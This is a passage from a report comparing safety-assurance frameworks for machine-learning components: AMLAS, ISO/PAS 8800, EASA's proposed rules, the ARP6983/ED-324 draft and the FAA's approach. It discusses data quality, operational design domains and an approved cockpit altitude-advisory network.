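| AMLAS (any autonomous system) | Voluntary guidance from the University of York, 2021 | Safety requirements for the component, derived from the hazards of the whole system | Relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (road vehicles) | Published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification | Safety requirements for the AI system, derived from those of the vehicle | Requirements for datasets, which developers manage throughout their life |
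| EASA's AI rules (aviation) | Proposed, not adopted | An ODD for the component, performance measures and explainability | Complete, representative, correctly labelled and traceable |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 (aviation) | Draft | Requirements and a logical architecture for the component | Quality criteria, and rules for collecting, preparing and dividing data |

Developers using Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) work through stages from the system's safety requirements to the deployed model, and each stage produces part of the assurance argument. Hodge and colleagues apply AMLAS's four data qualities to the operational design domain (ODD). The data must be complete, relevant (with nothing from outside the ODD), accurate (not distorted by collection or processing) and balanced (in proportions within and between classes that suit the purpose). They describe the training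 data as, in effect, an encoding of the written requirements.

SCSC compares AMLAS with its own objectives. One of these is that the system tolerates operational inputs inconsistent with its training inputs, which makes the monitor and the fallback part of the argument. SCSC acknowledges that its objectives are still better grounded in theory than in practice.

ISO/PAS 8800 also includes the assurance argument, testing and measures during operation.

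In Europe, EASA's first proposed rules cover systems that assist people or work alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026, and according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had still not published its responses in September. Meanwhile, applicants work from EASA's concept papers, which introduce *learning assurance*, the planned, systematic work of finding and correcting errors in the learning process so that the component meets its requirements and generalises well enough. Developers must test on independent data, quantify how well performance carries over to new cases, and show that converting the trained model for use in an aircraft has not made it worse. These demands match the later claims in the chain, including the one about the deployed program that the table left out.

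A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing ARP6983 / ED-324 as a shared standard for Europe and the United States. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026 and had about 1,800 comments from its first ballot to deal with, according to SAE International & EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It missed that date, and its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft. The page gives a new target of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for the supporting information and worked use cases.

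The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not change afterwards. It will also exclude aviation's two most critical assurance levels, A and B, and EASA initially applies the same limit. Engineers will set requirements for the whole system, and these will determine the requirements for performance, data quality and the development process. The slides describe safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is realistic about what data can show, but meeting the thresholds supports a safety claim only to the extent that the performance measure is connected to safety, and intersection over union failed in this respect.

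The FAA worries that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and not enough on the resulting model. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aerospace companies, report that the FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics of the finished model, including its precision, its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes, and whether the data cover all valid input values. The FAA also defines intended behaviour as what the model does inside its ODD and unintended behaviour as what it does outside. By that definition, a wrong answer inside the ODD counts as intended behaviour, so the requirements on precision and error have to exclude it.

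The FAA has already agreed on a way to approve one modest application. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, developed a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The company gave the FAA test results and a description of the network, its ODD, and its training data and process. The FAA accepted this kind of evidence as a means of compliance. It did not use the fact that the network was only one part of the software to justify a lower assurance level. The function only gives advice, and its level, D, is one of the least critical. The network also replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Engineers can run that algorithm to find the expected answer for any input, so performance on new cases is far easier to check than it would be for a pedestrian detector.
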